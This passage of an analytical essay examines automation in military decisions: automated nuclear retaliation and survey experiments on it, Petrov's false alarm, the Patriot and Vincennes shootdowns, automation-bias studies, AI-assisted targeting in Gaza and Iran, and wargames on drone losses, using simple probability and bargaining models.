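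In 1960 the American strategist Herman Kahn took this logic further by imagining a Doomsday Machine, a computer that would destroy all human life if an enemy crossed a stated line. Kahn conceded that the threat would be frightening and credible, but he rejected the machine because nobody could control it and one failure would kill everyone.

Perimeter was a much weaker commitment than Kahn's doomsday machine. Soviet leaders could leave it off, its crew could refuse to act, and it responded only to a nuclear explosion. Because the Soviet Union never announced it, its history provides no evidence on whether an automated threat would make an opponent back down.

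### Experiments on automated threats

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025; final version 2026) looked for such evidence in survey experiments in *Out of the Loop Again*. Their British respondents read a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia in 2030. In it, Vladimir Putin threatens to use at least one nuclear weapon against NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe if NATO attacks his troops in Estonia with missiles or strike aircraft.

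In one version, Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, Russian AI systems would launch automatically if early-warning sensors detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. Respondents then estimated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed Putin's line, and said whether they would support crossing it.

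| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Threats each person read | One | One | Both, in random order |
| Expected chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line | 12.3 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | About 39% either way |
| Support for crossing the line | Lower with automation | No significant difference | About 9 points lower with automation |
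| Expected chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher with automation | Higher with automation | No significant difference |

In the first study, 20 per cent of respondents strongly opposed crossing the line when the threat was automated, against 10.9 per cent when it was not. The second study was a harder test, because Schwartz and Horowitz removed the sentences stating explicitly that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision. Automation still affected belief in the threat, but its effect on willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

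The politicians' answers are harder to explain. Schwartz and Horowitz's theory is that automation works by making a threat more believable, but the members of parliament believed both threats equally and were still more willing to yield to the automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians were less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so worried more about the worst case. They also suggest that politicians might find it easier to justify backing down from something unprecedented, which resembles Johnson's point about contests of wills. The study did not test either explanation. The difference of nine percentage points is also small, equal to about ten people in a group of 117.

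A more serious limit is that respondents read that intelligence agencies had confirmed the automated system was on, whereas a real government would have to guess. Schwartz and Horowitz's later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), acknowledges that no state is likely to share the source code and that any state could gain by bluffing. The same problem affects the naval blockade discussed earlier, where an attacker cannot see whether the vessels are in autonomous mode. The experiments therefore show that an automated threat can have a modest additional effect on people who accept that it is real, but not that a state could convince an opponent of this in a crisis.

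Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automated threats to provoke a backlash, with respondents becoming more afraid of Russia and more supportive of military spending and of keeping British nuclear weapons. They found no significant effect on any of these in the first study, perhaps because any nuclear threat, automated or not, pushed answers close to the maximum. If there is really no backlash, governments have one less reason not to automate.

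### Petrov's decision

On the night of 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow. The satellite system indicated that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Petrov judged that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. In later interviews he said that a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles, that he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

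Petrov's job was to assess the warning and report it, and only the political leadership could decide to retaliate. His report still mattered a great deal. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces* describes a Russian procedure that relies on detected missile launches to establish that an attack has begun. But if Petrov had reported a real attack, senior commanders and political leaders would still have had to believe him. On Korobushin's timings, they could also have waited about 16 minutes for radar to show that no missiles were coming. The claim that Petrov saved the world assumes that all these later checks would have failed. They might have, because relations between the superpowers were very bad in 1983, but nobody can know.

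The lesson usually drawn from the case is that a person should stay in the loop because a person can doubt the machine. It does show that this is possible, but it can't show how often it happens. Suppose that people fail to catch a false alarm with probability $f$, the same each time. After $n$ successes and no failures, the highest value of $f$ that the evidence does not rule out at the usual 95 per cent level is

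$$f_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For Petrov's case alone, this limit is 95 per cent. False warnings of Soviet attacks also put American forces on alert in 1979 and 1980, according to the declassified documents used in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023). In 1995 Russian radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. Blair explained in PBS Frontline's *Bruce Blair* that the Russian military always takes an unidentified launch in that area seriously, because American missile submarines patrol there. Counting these as three further successes lowers the limit only to 53 per cent. Even that is too low, because if people had failed to recognise one of these alarms as false, there might have been no survivors to record the failure.

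People also caused some of the scares. The November 1979 alarm began when data from a training exercise got into the live American warning system. Norway had announced its 1995 launch in advance, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar operators. A fair comparison between people and machines would have to include the false alarms people cause as well as those they stop.

Two of Petrov's reasons would have been easy to program. A rule could require radar confirmation, or treat an attack by five missiles as implausible. His distrust of the satellite system is harder to reproduce, because it depended on knowledge that didn't come from the system itself. The case therefore supports keeping someone who understands how the sensors can fail, and who is free to say so, more than it supports requiring a person to approve each warning.

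### AI in early warning and nuclear command

Replacing Petrov's satellite software with a better system would not remove this problem. Suppose a warning system produces one false alarm every ten years, and the chance of a real attack in any year is one in a thousand. About one alarm in a hundred is then real. If AI reduces false alarms to one a century, about one alarm in eleven is real, so an officer should still start by doubting any alarm. But that officer may never have seen the system fail, and may be much less inclined to doubt it than Petrov was.

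There is little direct evidence on how officers would behave in this position. Resnick Samotin (2026), introducing a survey experiment on automation bias in armed forces, notes that evidence on how militaries use AI remains limited. In an undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration*, survey participants faced a crisis like Petrov's with an AI decision-support system, and the thesis reports evidence of automation bias. This is a reason for concern, but survey participants lack an officer's training and responsibility.

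Some uses of AI could make a false alarm less dangerous. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) that automation can give leaders more time to think by processing warnings faster. They note that armed forces have used older, rule-based software in nuclear operations for decades, but they considered machine learning too easy to fool for such work. Machine learning has improved enormously since 2019, but Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is hardly any real data on nuclear war to train it with, a problem that better models do not remove. Geist and Lohn report in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) that experts at RAND workshops saw a possible benefit in an AI adviser that reduced human error, but many feared that an enemy could hack it or manipulate its inputs.

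*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) lists further routes to disaster that researchers have proposed, including accidents, machine miscalculation, the speed of AI-enabled warfare and the loss of human "firebreaks" against escalation. These firebreaks can be lost even if no one gives software the power to launch. If one AI system assesses the warning, another recommends the response, and an officer has two minutes to approve it, a person remains in the loop but may have no more independent information than Perimeter's duty crew would have had.

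States that doubt their ability to retaliate have the most reason to accept such risks. The Soviet Union built Perimeter because of this doubt. In 2019, two American analysts, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, proposed a US version for a similar reason, arguing that stealthy cruise missiles and hypersonic weapons could leave a president too little time to respond. Geist and Lohn see the same fear behind a Russian nuclear-armed underwater drone, revealed in 2015, which would need some autonomy because communicating with anything deep underwater is hard.

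Conventional weapons can add to this fear too. Horowitz and colleagues warn that autonomous systems might find and follow missile submarines, or give one side such an advantage in conventional war that the weaker side relies more on its nuclear weapons. RAND's experts disagreed about whether AI could track an enemy's missile launchers, but Geist and Lohn point out that the mere belief that it could would be destabilising. A state could therefore move towards automatic retaliation because of what a rival's uncrewed submarines and drones appear able to do, even if the rival bought them for a different purpose. Schwartz and Horowitz mainly advise nuclear powers to make their retaliatory forces harder to destroy, which reduces the temptation to automate without requiring anyone to inspect software.

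## Operators who approve what the machine proposes: Patriot, the Vincennes and AI targeting

Nuclear false alarms are too rare to show how often people catch a machine's mistakes. Air-defence crews must decide more often whether a reported threat is real, and some have fired on aircraft that were not threats. In 2003 US Patriot crews accepted wrong classifications from their software and killed three friendly airmen. In 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes misread mostly accurate data and shot down an airliner, killing 290 people.

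### Patriot in Iraq, 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, a Royal Air Force Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A US Patriot battery was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Patriot's software classifies an object by its flight profile and other characteristics, including whether it answers an electronic identification signal. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, and the Tornado's descent met them. The British board of inquiry thought the criteria should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq was known to have.

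The Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification signal and got no answer. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. The Tornado's pilot and navigator died instantly. The board found that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

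Both the aircraft and the battery had identification problems. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a loss of power that the cockpit instruments did not show. The battery could send encrypted identification signals but lacked the codes for a simpler, unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working apart from headquarters, not that the weapon fired by itself. US Central Command's investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

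Eleven days later, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying his F/A-18 back to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. Two Patriot batteries reported an incoming Iraqi missile to a command centre, which ordered the targeted battery to prepare to launch, according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*. White died in the shootdown that followed. Investigators concluded that operators at both batteries and the command centre had mistaken his aircraft for a missile, The Washington Post (2004) reported. Their three judgements were closer to one check than three if the batteries' software shared a weakness and the command centre relied on the batteries' reports.

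*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army study of how people and the system worked together, counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units during the invasion. Nine were against real ballistic missiles and two against friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. One of the two aircraft was the Tornado, the only target that an American battery engaged as an anti-radiation missile. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 sorties. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even very rare misclassifications can account for a large share of engagements.

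The Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack but not a sky full of friendly aircraft. Crews had learned to trust the software. Earlier tests had shown that it tended to misclassify aircraft, but Hawley found that the crews' training, which relied on rote drills, did not cover this problem. Army investigators considered Patriot too lethal for "crews trained to such a limited standard". Nobody had given the crews as good a reason to doubt their system as Petrov had to doubt his satellites, which he knew were new and unproven.

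Hawley and the Defense Science Board both recommended giving operators more control. But a crew that waits for more evidence also gives a real missile more time to arrive. The nine ballistic missiles that Patriot engaged did no damage to coalition forces. More control would help most if operators also had better information, such as a working link to headquarters and training on false alarms. Without these, a crew with more authority over the system might approve the same mistake.

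### The Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian military aircraft also used. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire seven minutes and five seconds after the ship first detected the Airbus. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew* reported that his crew had mistaken the plane for an F-14 fighter.

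The crew first labelled the aircraft "unidentified assumed hostile". They mistook it for an F-14 after an operator picked up a military code that US intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) suggests that the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. The operator had pointed the ship's identification equipment at the airfield, and it did not follow the airliner unless he moved it by hand. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else challenged the F-14 identification.

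Then a sailor who relayed information about aircraft began reporting that this one was descending towards the ship. His console would have shown it climbing, and it was above 13,000 feet when Rogers gave the order. The officer advising Rogers on air defence repeated the reports without checking his own console. Rogers was concentrating on the gunboats, and the large display he used could not show altitude in real time. Once the aircraft was within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide. A medical team that examined the crew's behaviour suggested "scenario fulfillment" as an explanation, in which a person under stress who expects an attack rejects information that does not fit.

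American commanders disagreed about how much the altitude reports mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft had left a military airfield, was heading straight for the ship and had not answered repeated warnings. Crowe may be right that Rogers would have fired anyway. But nobody told Rogers that the aircraft was climbing, which would have given him reason to recheck the F-14 identification.

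The Vincennes crew misidentified the airliner themselves and overlooked data that should have made them doubt their identification. The case nevertheless has a misleading reputation as one in which people overruled a machine. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as an airliner and that the crew rejected this. Crowe contradicts them, writing that the sensor data were accurate but that Aegis was never supposed to identify the type of aircraft, which remained a matter for human judgement.

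The Patriot crews should have trusted their system less, while the Vincennes crew should have paid more attention to theirs. Requiring a person to approve each shot would not have prevented either disaster, because people did approve them. Equipment design contributed to both, although the immediate error on the Vincennes was human. Crowe recommended changing the displays so a captain could see at a glance whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

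### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias takes two forms. In an error of commission, a person follows a machine's wrong advice, as the Patriot crew did with the Tornado. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested how people respond to advice in an experiment with 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten more partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each.

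In most rounds, participants then received a recommendation and could change their answer. The recommendation came from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, described as either extensively tested and trained or still being tested. Horowitz and Kahn also randomly varied whether the advice was correct. In a control condition, participants received no advice and kept their first answer.

Participants who received advice changed their answer 23 per cent of the time. When the advice came from AI, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer an estimated 20 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for people with somewhat more and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as overconfidence among beginners, who know enough to be impressed by AI but not enough to recognise its limits.

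But changing an answer is not always a mistake. On average, participants identified only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft correctly, barely better than guessing, so many of them had good reason to listen to a well-tested adviser. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants were in the group with the most AI knowledge, who answered both knowledge questions correctly. The experiment shows that people's background affects how readily they take advice, but this measure is weak evidence of how often advice leads them into error.

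Kahn and colleagues came closer to measuring such errors when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

| | West Point cadets | Young civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Practice aircraft identified correctly | 77% | 52% |
| Answers changed after advice from AI or a human | 14% | 23% |
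| Estimated chance of following wrong AI advice, easier rounds | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Easier rounds with an AI adviser coded as algorithm aversion | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets were less than half as likely as the civilians to follow wrong AI advice, and they were more sensitive to how well tested the adviser was. Both results are encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused the difference, because the cadets knew more about AI and the civilians took part in 2022, before most people had used AI chatbots. The cadets were also students, and they were not under fire when they looked at the pictures.

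The last row probably exaggerates how often both groups rejected good advice. The cadets' figure comes from 516 rounds. Each of the 236 cadets played five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions included an AI adviser, so there should be about 524 easier rounds with an AI adviser in all ($236 \times 5 \times 4/9$). The 516 therefore appear to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's first answer. A cadet who was already right and kept the answer would then count as averse to algorithms. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people may keep an answer because they are confident in it rather than because they distrust AI.

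The experiment also measured only errors of commission, so it could not show whether people relax when a system gives no warning. That may be the more common danger for someone supervising a reliable machine. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Users of better software might therefore catch a smaller share of its mistakes, even though it would make fewer of them.

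### AI target recommendation in Gaza and Iran

Patriot crews respond to an object already in the air. Decision-support systems for targeting can propose buildings or people to attack, sometimes long before a strike, so reviewers often have time to check a proposal unless proposals arrive faster than they can check them.

In Gaza, Israel's armed forces have used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, to recommend targets and search large databases of suspected combatants. Early press reports said operators had only seconds to review each target Lavender proposed. Kahn and colleagues think this was probably wrong. Drawing on a 2024 Washington Post investigation, they say Israel's use of Lavender instead reflected the level of confidence commanders were willing to accept.

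If they are right, automation bias may not have been the main problem. Suppose commanders allow strikes when a system gives at least a 90 per cent chance that a target is correct, and its estimates are accurate. Up to one target in ten could then be wrong because of the threshold the commanders chose, even if every operator follows the rules. A longer review would help only if operators had other evidence and the authority to reject a proposal.

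Review times are therefore hard to interpret without approval rates. An operator who spends ten minutes on each target and approves them all may be a weaker check than one who spends two minutes and rejects a fifth. Kahn and colleagues give no approval rate for Lavender, and without one, readers cannot tell from the early reports or their correction how much the human review achieved.

The United States used AI targeting on a larger scale in the war that it and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. Its main system, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines satellite images, surveillance and other intelligence for military planners. Before the war, 20 people in a US Army corps used Maven to match the performance of a targeting team of more than 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to Kahn and colleagues. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*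 reports that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war.

Reviewing 1,000 targets at ten minutes each would take 167 hours, which 21 people could do in a day by working eight-hour shifts. The number of targets therefore does not prove that people approved them without looking, but it does show that careful review depends on having enough staff. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report warning that human oversight of lethal decisions was underfunded.

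The US military says people remain in charge. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said that AI helped his staff process information quickly but that humans made the final decisions about what to attack and when. In a Bloomberg report on NDTV, a Pentagon official said the department's AI does not "autonomously select or strike targets", and the revised US targeting doctrine warns against over-reliance on AI without human oversight. These statements describe who has authority, but not how long reviewers spend on each target or how often they reject one.

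### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that 123 children were killed, and other reports give about 120. The Pentagon has not published its full investigation. Most of what is known about the causes comes from officials who described the findings to journalists.

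Their accounts agree that the school stood on land that once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and that a US intelligence database still listed it as a military site. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite images showed a playground, sports markings, and walls and separate entrances dividing the school from the compound. An analyst had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but recorded them in a tool not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates.

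AI was part of the targeting process, but there is no public evidence that it independently chose to attack the school. It is unclear whether Maven proposed the school as a target or only displayed it after people had chosen it. US rules provide for an optional check of the intelligence behind a target, and The Decoder reports that nobody has established whether Central Command carried it out. The public accounts also leave out who approved the target and how long they spent on it.

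Outlook India reports that Central Command staff relied heavily on Maven and apparently expected it to notice out-of-date intelligence. If so, they made an error of omission by treating the lack of a warning as evidence that the information was sound. The West Point experiment could not measure errors of this kind. Palantir denies that its software has been shown to be at fault, and says the company was not responsible for the data fed into it or for spotting gaps in the intelligence.

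AI therefore had some part in the bombing of the school but was not solely responsible for it. An officer using the same database without AI could have made the same mistake. The more plausible criticism of Maven is that it let planners act on old information faster, and perhaps made that information look more reliable than it was. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports a Ukrainian drone developer's view that the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare. But the available evidence suggests a more ordinary failure, in which an analyst found the crucial fact and it never reached the people choosing targets.

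AI might even have helped at Minab. Some targeting experts want software to compare military records with public sources such as Google Maps and flag any contradiction for a person to review. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence. Such a tool would reduce the risk of a similar strike, but only if staff did not treat the absence of a flag as proof that a site was military.

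### How such errors can escalate a conflict

Nobody in authority on the Vincennes intended to attack an airliner, so any wider fighting that followed would have been accidental escalation. But governments respond to what they believe happened, and Iran and the United States could each see themselves as the injured party. Iran maintained that the United States had shot down Flight 655 deliberately. *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655* (Ghasemi, 2004) lists 66 children and 38 non-Iranians among the dead. Crowe argued that Iran bore the principal responsibility because it had let an airliner fly into a gun battle.

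The shootdown did not lead to a wider war. About two weeks later, Iran accepted a UN ceasefire in its war with Iraq. One common interpretation is that the shootdown helped persuade Iranian leaders to accept, because they saw it as a sign that the United States was entering the war on Iraq's side and concluded that they could not win. A government that was less exhausted, or that believed it had to strike before the Americans did, could have escalated instead.

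Better technology can make such a misunderstanding more likely after an accident. Suppose that, in a tense year, a government thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that its rival will shoot down an airliner deliberately and a 1 in 1,000 chance that it will do so by mistake. If an airliner is shot down, the government should put the chance that it was deliberate at about 9 per cent. Now suppose that the rival's new equipment reduces the chance of a mistake to 1 in 20,000. Accidents become much rarer, but if an airliner is shot down, the government's estimate that it was deliberate rises to about 67 per cent. A state that advertises the precision of its AI may therefore find it harder to convince an enemy that a strike was a mistake.

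Trust between the governments matters too. After the Tornado's loss, British investigators had access to the wreckage and American witness statements, and they praised the US Army's cooperation. In 1988 US investigators had to ask Iran through diplomatic channels for the airliner's flight recorder and wreckage. Unlike Iran, Britain could check the American explanation and had little reason to suspect a deliberate attack, because the US was its ally.

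The Minab strike came after the war had begun, but it can make the war harder to settle. A UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was directly responsible for the strike, which Washington denies, and Iranian embassies have demanded that those responsible be held accountable. A record of what Maven displayed and what its users approved might help show that the strike was a mistake. Releasing it would also show Iran how the United States chooses its targets, so the Pentagon has a strong reason to keep it secret.

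## When a drone is shot down instead of a crewed aircraft

Iran could hardly ignore the deaths aboard Flight 655. A government that loses a drone has lost no crew, so it can more easily let the matter drop. Removing the crew may therefore stop some incidents from growing into wars, but it may also make governments more willing to risk an incident.

### The shootdowns of 2015 and 2019

In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone that had strayed into its airspace, and Russia publicly ignored the incident. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia responded with air strikes on Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. *Wargame of Drones* (2022), by Erik Lin-Greenberg, an MIT political scientist who commands a US Air Force reserve squadron, opens with this contrast.

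In June 2019, Iran shot down a $130 million US Navy drone. President Donald Trump called off a planned air strike, and the United States retaliated with a cyberattack instead. Trump said that nobody had been in the drone and that a crew would have made "a big, big difference". In 1969, North Korea shot down a crewed US reconnaissance plane, killing 31 Americans, and the United States responded with a large military mobilisation.

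The two Turkish shootdowns are a useful comparison because they involved the same countries only a month apart, but the crew was not the only difference. The jet was the second aircraft Russia had lost to Turkey in a short time, and Russia could avoid admitting that the drone was its own. Staying silent is much harder when a pilot has been killed or captured. After the Soviet Union shot down and captured the American pilot Gary Powers in 1960, a summit between Eisenhower and Khrushchev collapsed. Lin-Greenberg thinks the summit would very likely have gone ahead if Powers's aircraft had been a drone (Dizikes 2025, *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*). Nobody can test this, but both governments could plausibly have kept quiet, because the Soviet Union would have been embarrassed to admit that an intruder had got in and the United States would have had no prisoner to get back.

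### Lin-Greenberg's wargames

We cannot know what Russia would have done in November 2015 if the jet had been a drone. Lin-Greenberg tried to address this problem with wargames that repeated the same imaginary crisis and changed only the aircraft (*Game of Drones*, Lin-Greenberg, 2019). He held them at MIT Lincoln Labs and Harvard in autumn 2017, randomly assigning 28 people with military experience to seven teams of three to five. Half of the participants had worked in air defence or drone operations. Each team played a US planning cell at a regional air operations centre and had 30 minutes to draw up a response for a senior commander.

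In the scenario, a fictional US ally called Dakastan has a border dispute with its neighbour, Katunia. A Katunian missile shoots down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft in Dakastani airspace, and the wreckage falls in Katunia. Four teams read that the aircraft was a Predator drone, and the other three read that it was a crewed MC-12 Liberty and that all four people aboard had died. The table shows how many teams recommended each action or raised each concern.

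| | Drone lost (4 teams) | Crewed aircraft lost (3 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended military strikes | 0 | 3 |
| Recommended a military recovery operation | 1, only "if easy" | 2 |
| Wanted to weaken Katunia's forces | 0 | 3 |
| Wanted to punish Katunia | 0 | 2 |
| Worried that retaliation would escalate the crisis | 4 | 2 |
| Worried about looking weak | 3 | 2 |

The drone teams combined diplomacy with limited military moves. One moved its reconnaissance flights away from the border and asked diplomats to condemn the attack, while another planned fighter escorts for future drones and threatened sanctions. "We are not going to war over a Predator," one participant said. Among the crewed-aircraft teams, two wanted to hit Katunian military facilities, and the third planned to attack any forces that interfered with recovering the bodies. Even these teams tried to limit the damage. One argued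 over whether to move forces into position first or strike at once, then settled on destroying a single missile site with an aircraft that would stay in friendly airspace.

Three of the four teams that lost a drone worried that doing too little would make the United States look weak, and one threatened to use force if Katunia attacked again. The results therefore apply to the first drone a country loses, and a fifth or tenth loss might bring a harsher response. Lin-Greenberg expects repeated losses to weaken restraint, sooner in countries with few drones to spare.

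He also says that seven games are too few for statistical inference. But because teams were assigned at random, the probability of this result arising by luck can be calculated. Suppose the type of aircraft made no difference and three of the seven teams would have recommended strikes either way. There are 35 ways to choose three teams out of seven, so the chance that all three would be in the crewed-aircraft group is one in 35, or about 3 per cent. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation. The size of the effect is much less certain. By the formula used earlier for Petrov's false alarm, the true strike rate for drone teams could be as high as 53 per cent, even though none of the four recommended a strike.

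The games could not separate the effect of having a crew aboard from the effect of the crew's deaths, because everyone aboard the MC-12 died. Lin-Greenberg therefore ran a survey experiment with 158 US military officers. Some read about a lost drone, and others about a crewed aircraft whose pilot was killed, captured or rescued. They chose one of five responses: no action, a diplomatic protest, economic sanctions, a show of force, or a limited air strike on the missile site. On average, the officers chose milder responses for the drone than for the crewed aircraft, even when the pilot survived, so deaths cannot fully explain the difference.

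All the participants in both studies had American military backgrounds. Elected leaders may care more about public opinion, although Trump's reaction in 2019 followed the same pattern. Nobody played Katunia, so each game ended when the team had a plan, before any reply. The results therefore show how forceful a first response might be, but not whether a war would follow. The aircraft also differed in price ($17 million for the MC-12 and just over $4 million for the Predator), but this probably mattered little, since the teams that lost the crewed plane talked about the crew and never mentioned money.

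More importantly, both studies give little direct evidence about autonomous weapons, because they vary whether a crew is aboard but not who decides to fire. Lin-Greenberg told Dizikes that what happens as drones become more autonomous is still an open question.

### Does cheaper war mean more war?

*The Remote Revolution* (Lin-Greenberg, 2025) adds case studies of American and Israeli drone operations. Lin-Greenberg argues that drones make retaliation less likely but also lead governments to use force where they would not have risked a crew. He calls this a moral hazard, an insurance term for the tendency to take more risks when protected from the consequences. Schleusener, in *Bringing Democratic Accountability To Remote Weapons*, quotes the book's prediction of "more but milder conflicts".

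A country may also be more willing to shoot down a drone if it expects no retaliation, and Lin-Greenberg reports finding this in another wargame. Uncrewed aircraft may therefore fly more missions and be shot at more often, whether or not they show less resolve than crewed ones.

The publisher's summary goes too far in saying the book proves "conclusively" that drones are far less destabilising than people commonly argue. Lin-Greenberg calls the trends "probabilistic rather than deterministic", and some conflicts with drones have been severe. Azerbaijan relied on drones in the 2020 Nagorno-Karabakh war, which was a full-scale war, and Schleusener cites this as an example of how drones widen a government's options.

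Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) are far more worried about how wars begin. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, they argue that an attacker that replaces soldiers with machines loses fewer of its own people and so faces less political backlash at home. They expect well-matched rivals to fight more small conflicts, any of which could grow. They also expect less domestic opposition to wars of aggression against much weaker enemies. The weaker side, unable to kill many of the attacker's soldiers, may turn to terrorism or assassination instead.

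On this argument, better weapons make the problem worse even if they kill fewer civilians, because they can replace more soldiers. Keeping a human in the loop would not be enough, because an operator can approve every shot from a safe distance. Simmons-Edler and colleagues therefore recommend that armed forces never send autonomous weapons into combat without a meaningful human presence on the same battlefield.

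They argue for the effect without measuring it. Lin-Greenberg cites studies finding that US presidents, national security officials and the American public are more willing to support sending drones than crewed aircraft. These findings support the first step of the argument, but a president willing to send a drone on a mission may still be unwilling to start a war.

A model of bargaining, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, helps to show how much follows from cheaper war. Two countries, A and B, are in dispute over something worth 1 to each of them, such as the oil under a border district. They can divide it or fight for all of it. If they fight, A wins with probability $p$, and the war costs the two sides $c_A$ and $c_B$ in lives, money and political trouble. A will accept a share $x$ only if it is at least as good as fighting, and the same goes for B, so a peaceful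 deal must satisfy

$$p - c_A \le x \le p + c_B$$

Suppose A has a 0.6 chance of winning and each side loses 0.2 by fighting, whoever wins. War is worth 0.4 to A (0.6 − 0.2), so A accepts any share of at least 0.4. War is worth 0.2 to B (0.4 − 0.2), so B will let A have as much as 0.8. Both sides prefer any division between those limits to fighting.

Suppose that uncrewed forces reduce A's cost to 0.05. A will no longer accept less than 0.55, so if its current share is 0.5, it has reason to demand more even though its chance of winning has not changed. B would still rather give up as much as 0.8 than fight, so war does not automatically follow. In this model, the first effect of A's lower cost is that A gets a better deal by threatening war.

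War becomes more likely when the two sides misjudge each other. If B has not realised that A's costs have fallen, it may insist on a division that leaves A with 0.45. A would once have accepted this, but now it prefers to fight. Lower costs also make disagreement about who would win more dangerous. Suppose A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, while B puts A's chance at 0.6. With costs of 0.2 each, A accepts anything from 0.55 and B concedes up to 0.8, so they can still settle. If both sides' costs fall to 0.05, A demands at least 0.70 and B concedes at most 0.65, so no deal is possible.

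The model therefore supports a narrower version of the claim by Simmons-Edler and colleagues. When governments would lose less by fighting, there is less room for error, and the frequency of war depends on how well they can judge each other's strength and likely losses. This is harder when a weapon's abilities depend on hidden software.

Lin-Greenberg mainly studies what happens after an incident, while Simmons-Edler and colleagues are mainly concerned with how often force is used, so both could be right. For example, a government with only crewed aircraft might get into four incidents a year, each with a 10 per cent chance of escalating into a wider conflict. That gives an expected 0.4 escalations a year. If drones cut the risk to 2.5 per cent per incident but the government got into 20 incidents a year, the expected number would rise to 0.5, even though each incident would be a quarter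 as likely to escalate.

At these risks, the break-even point is 16 incidents a year. The figures are invented, and the experiments can't provide real ones because they start from a shootdown that has already happened. The calculation also treats every escalation as equally harmful. If conflicts that begin with drones stay smaller, 0.5 of them a year could do less harm than 0.4 a year that begin with crewed aircraft.

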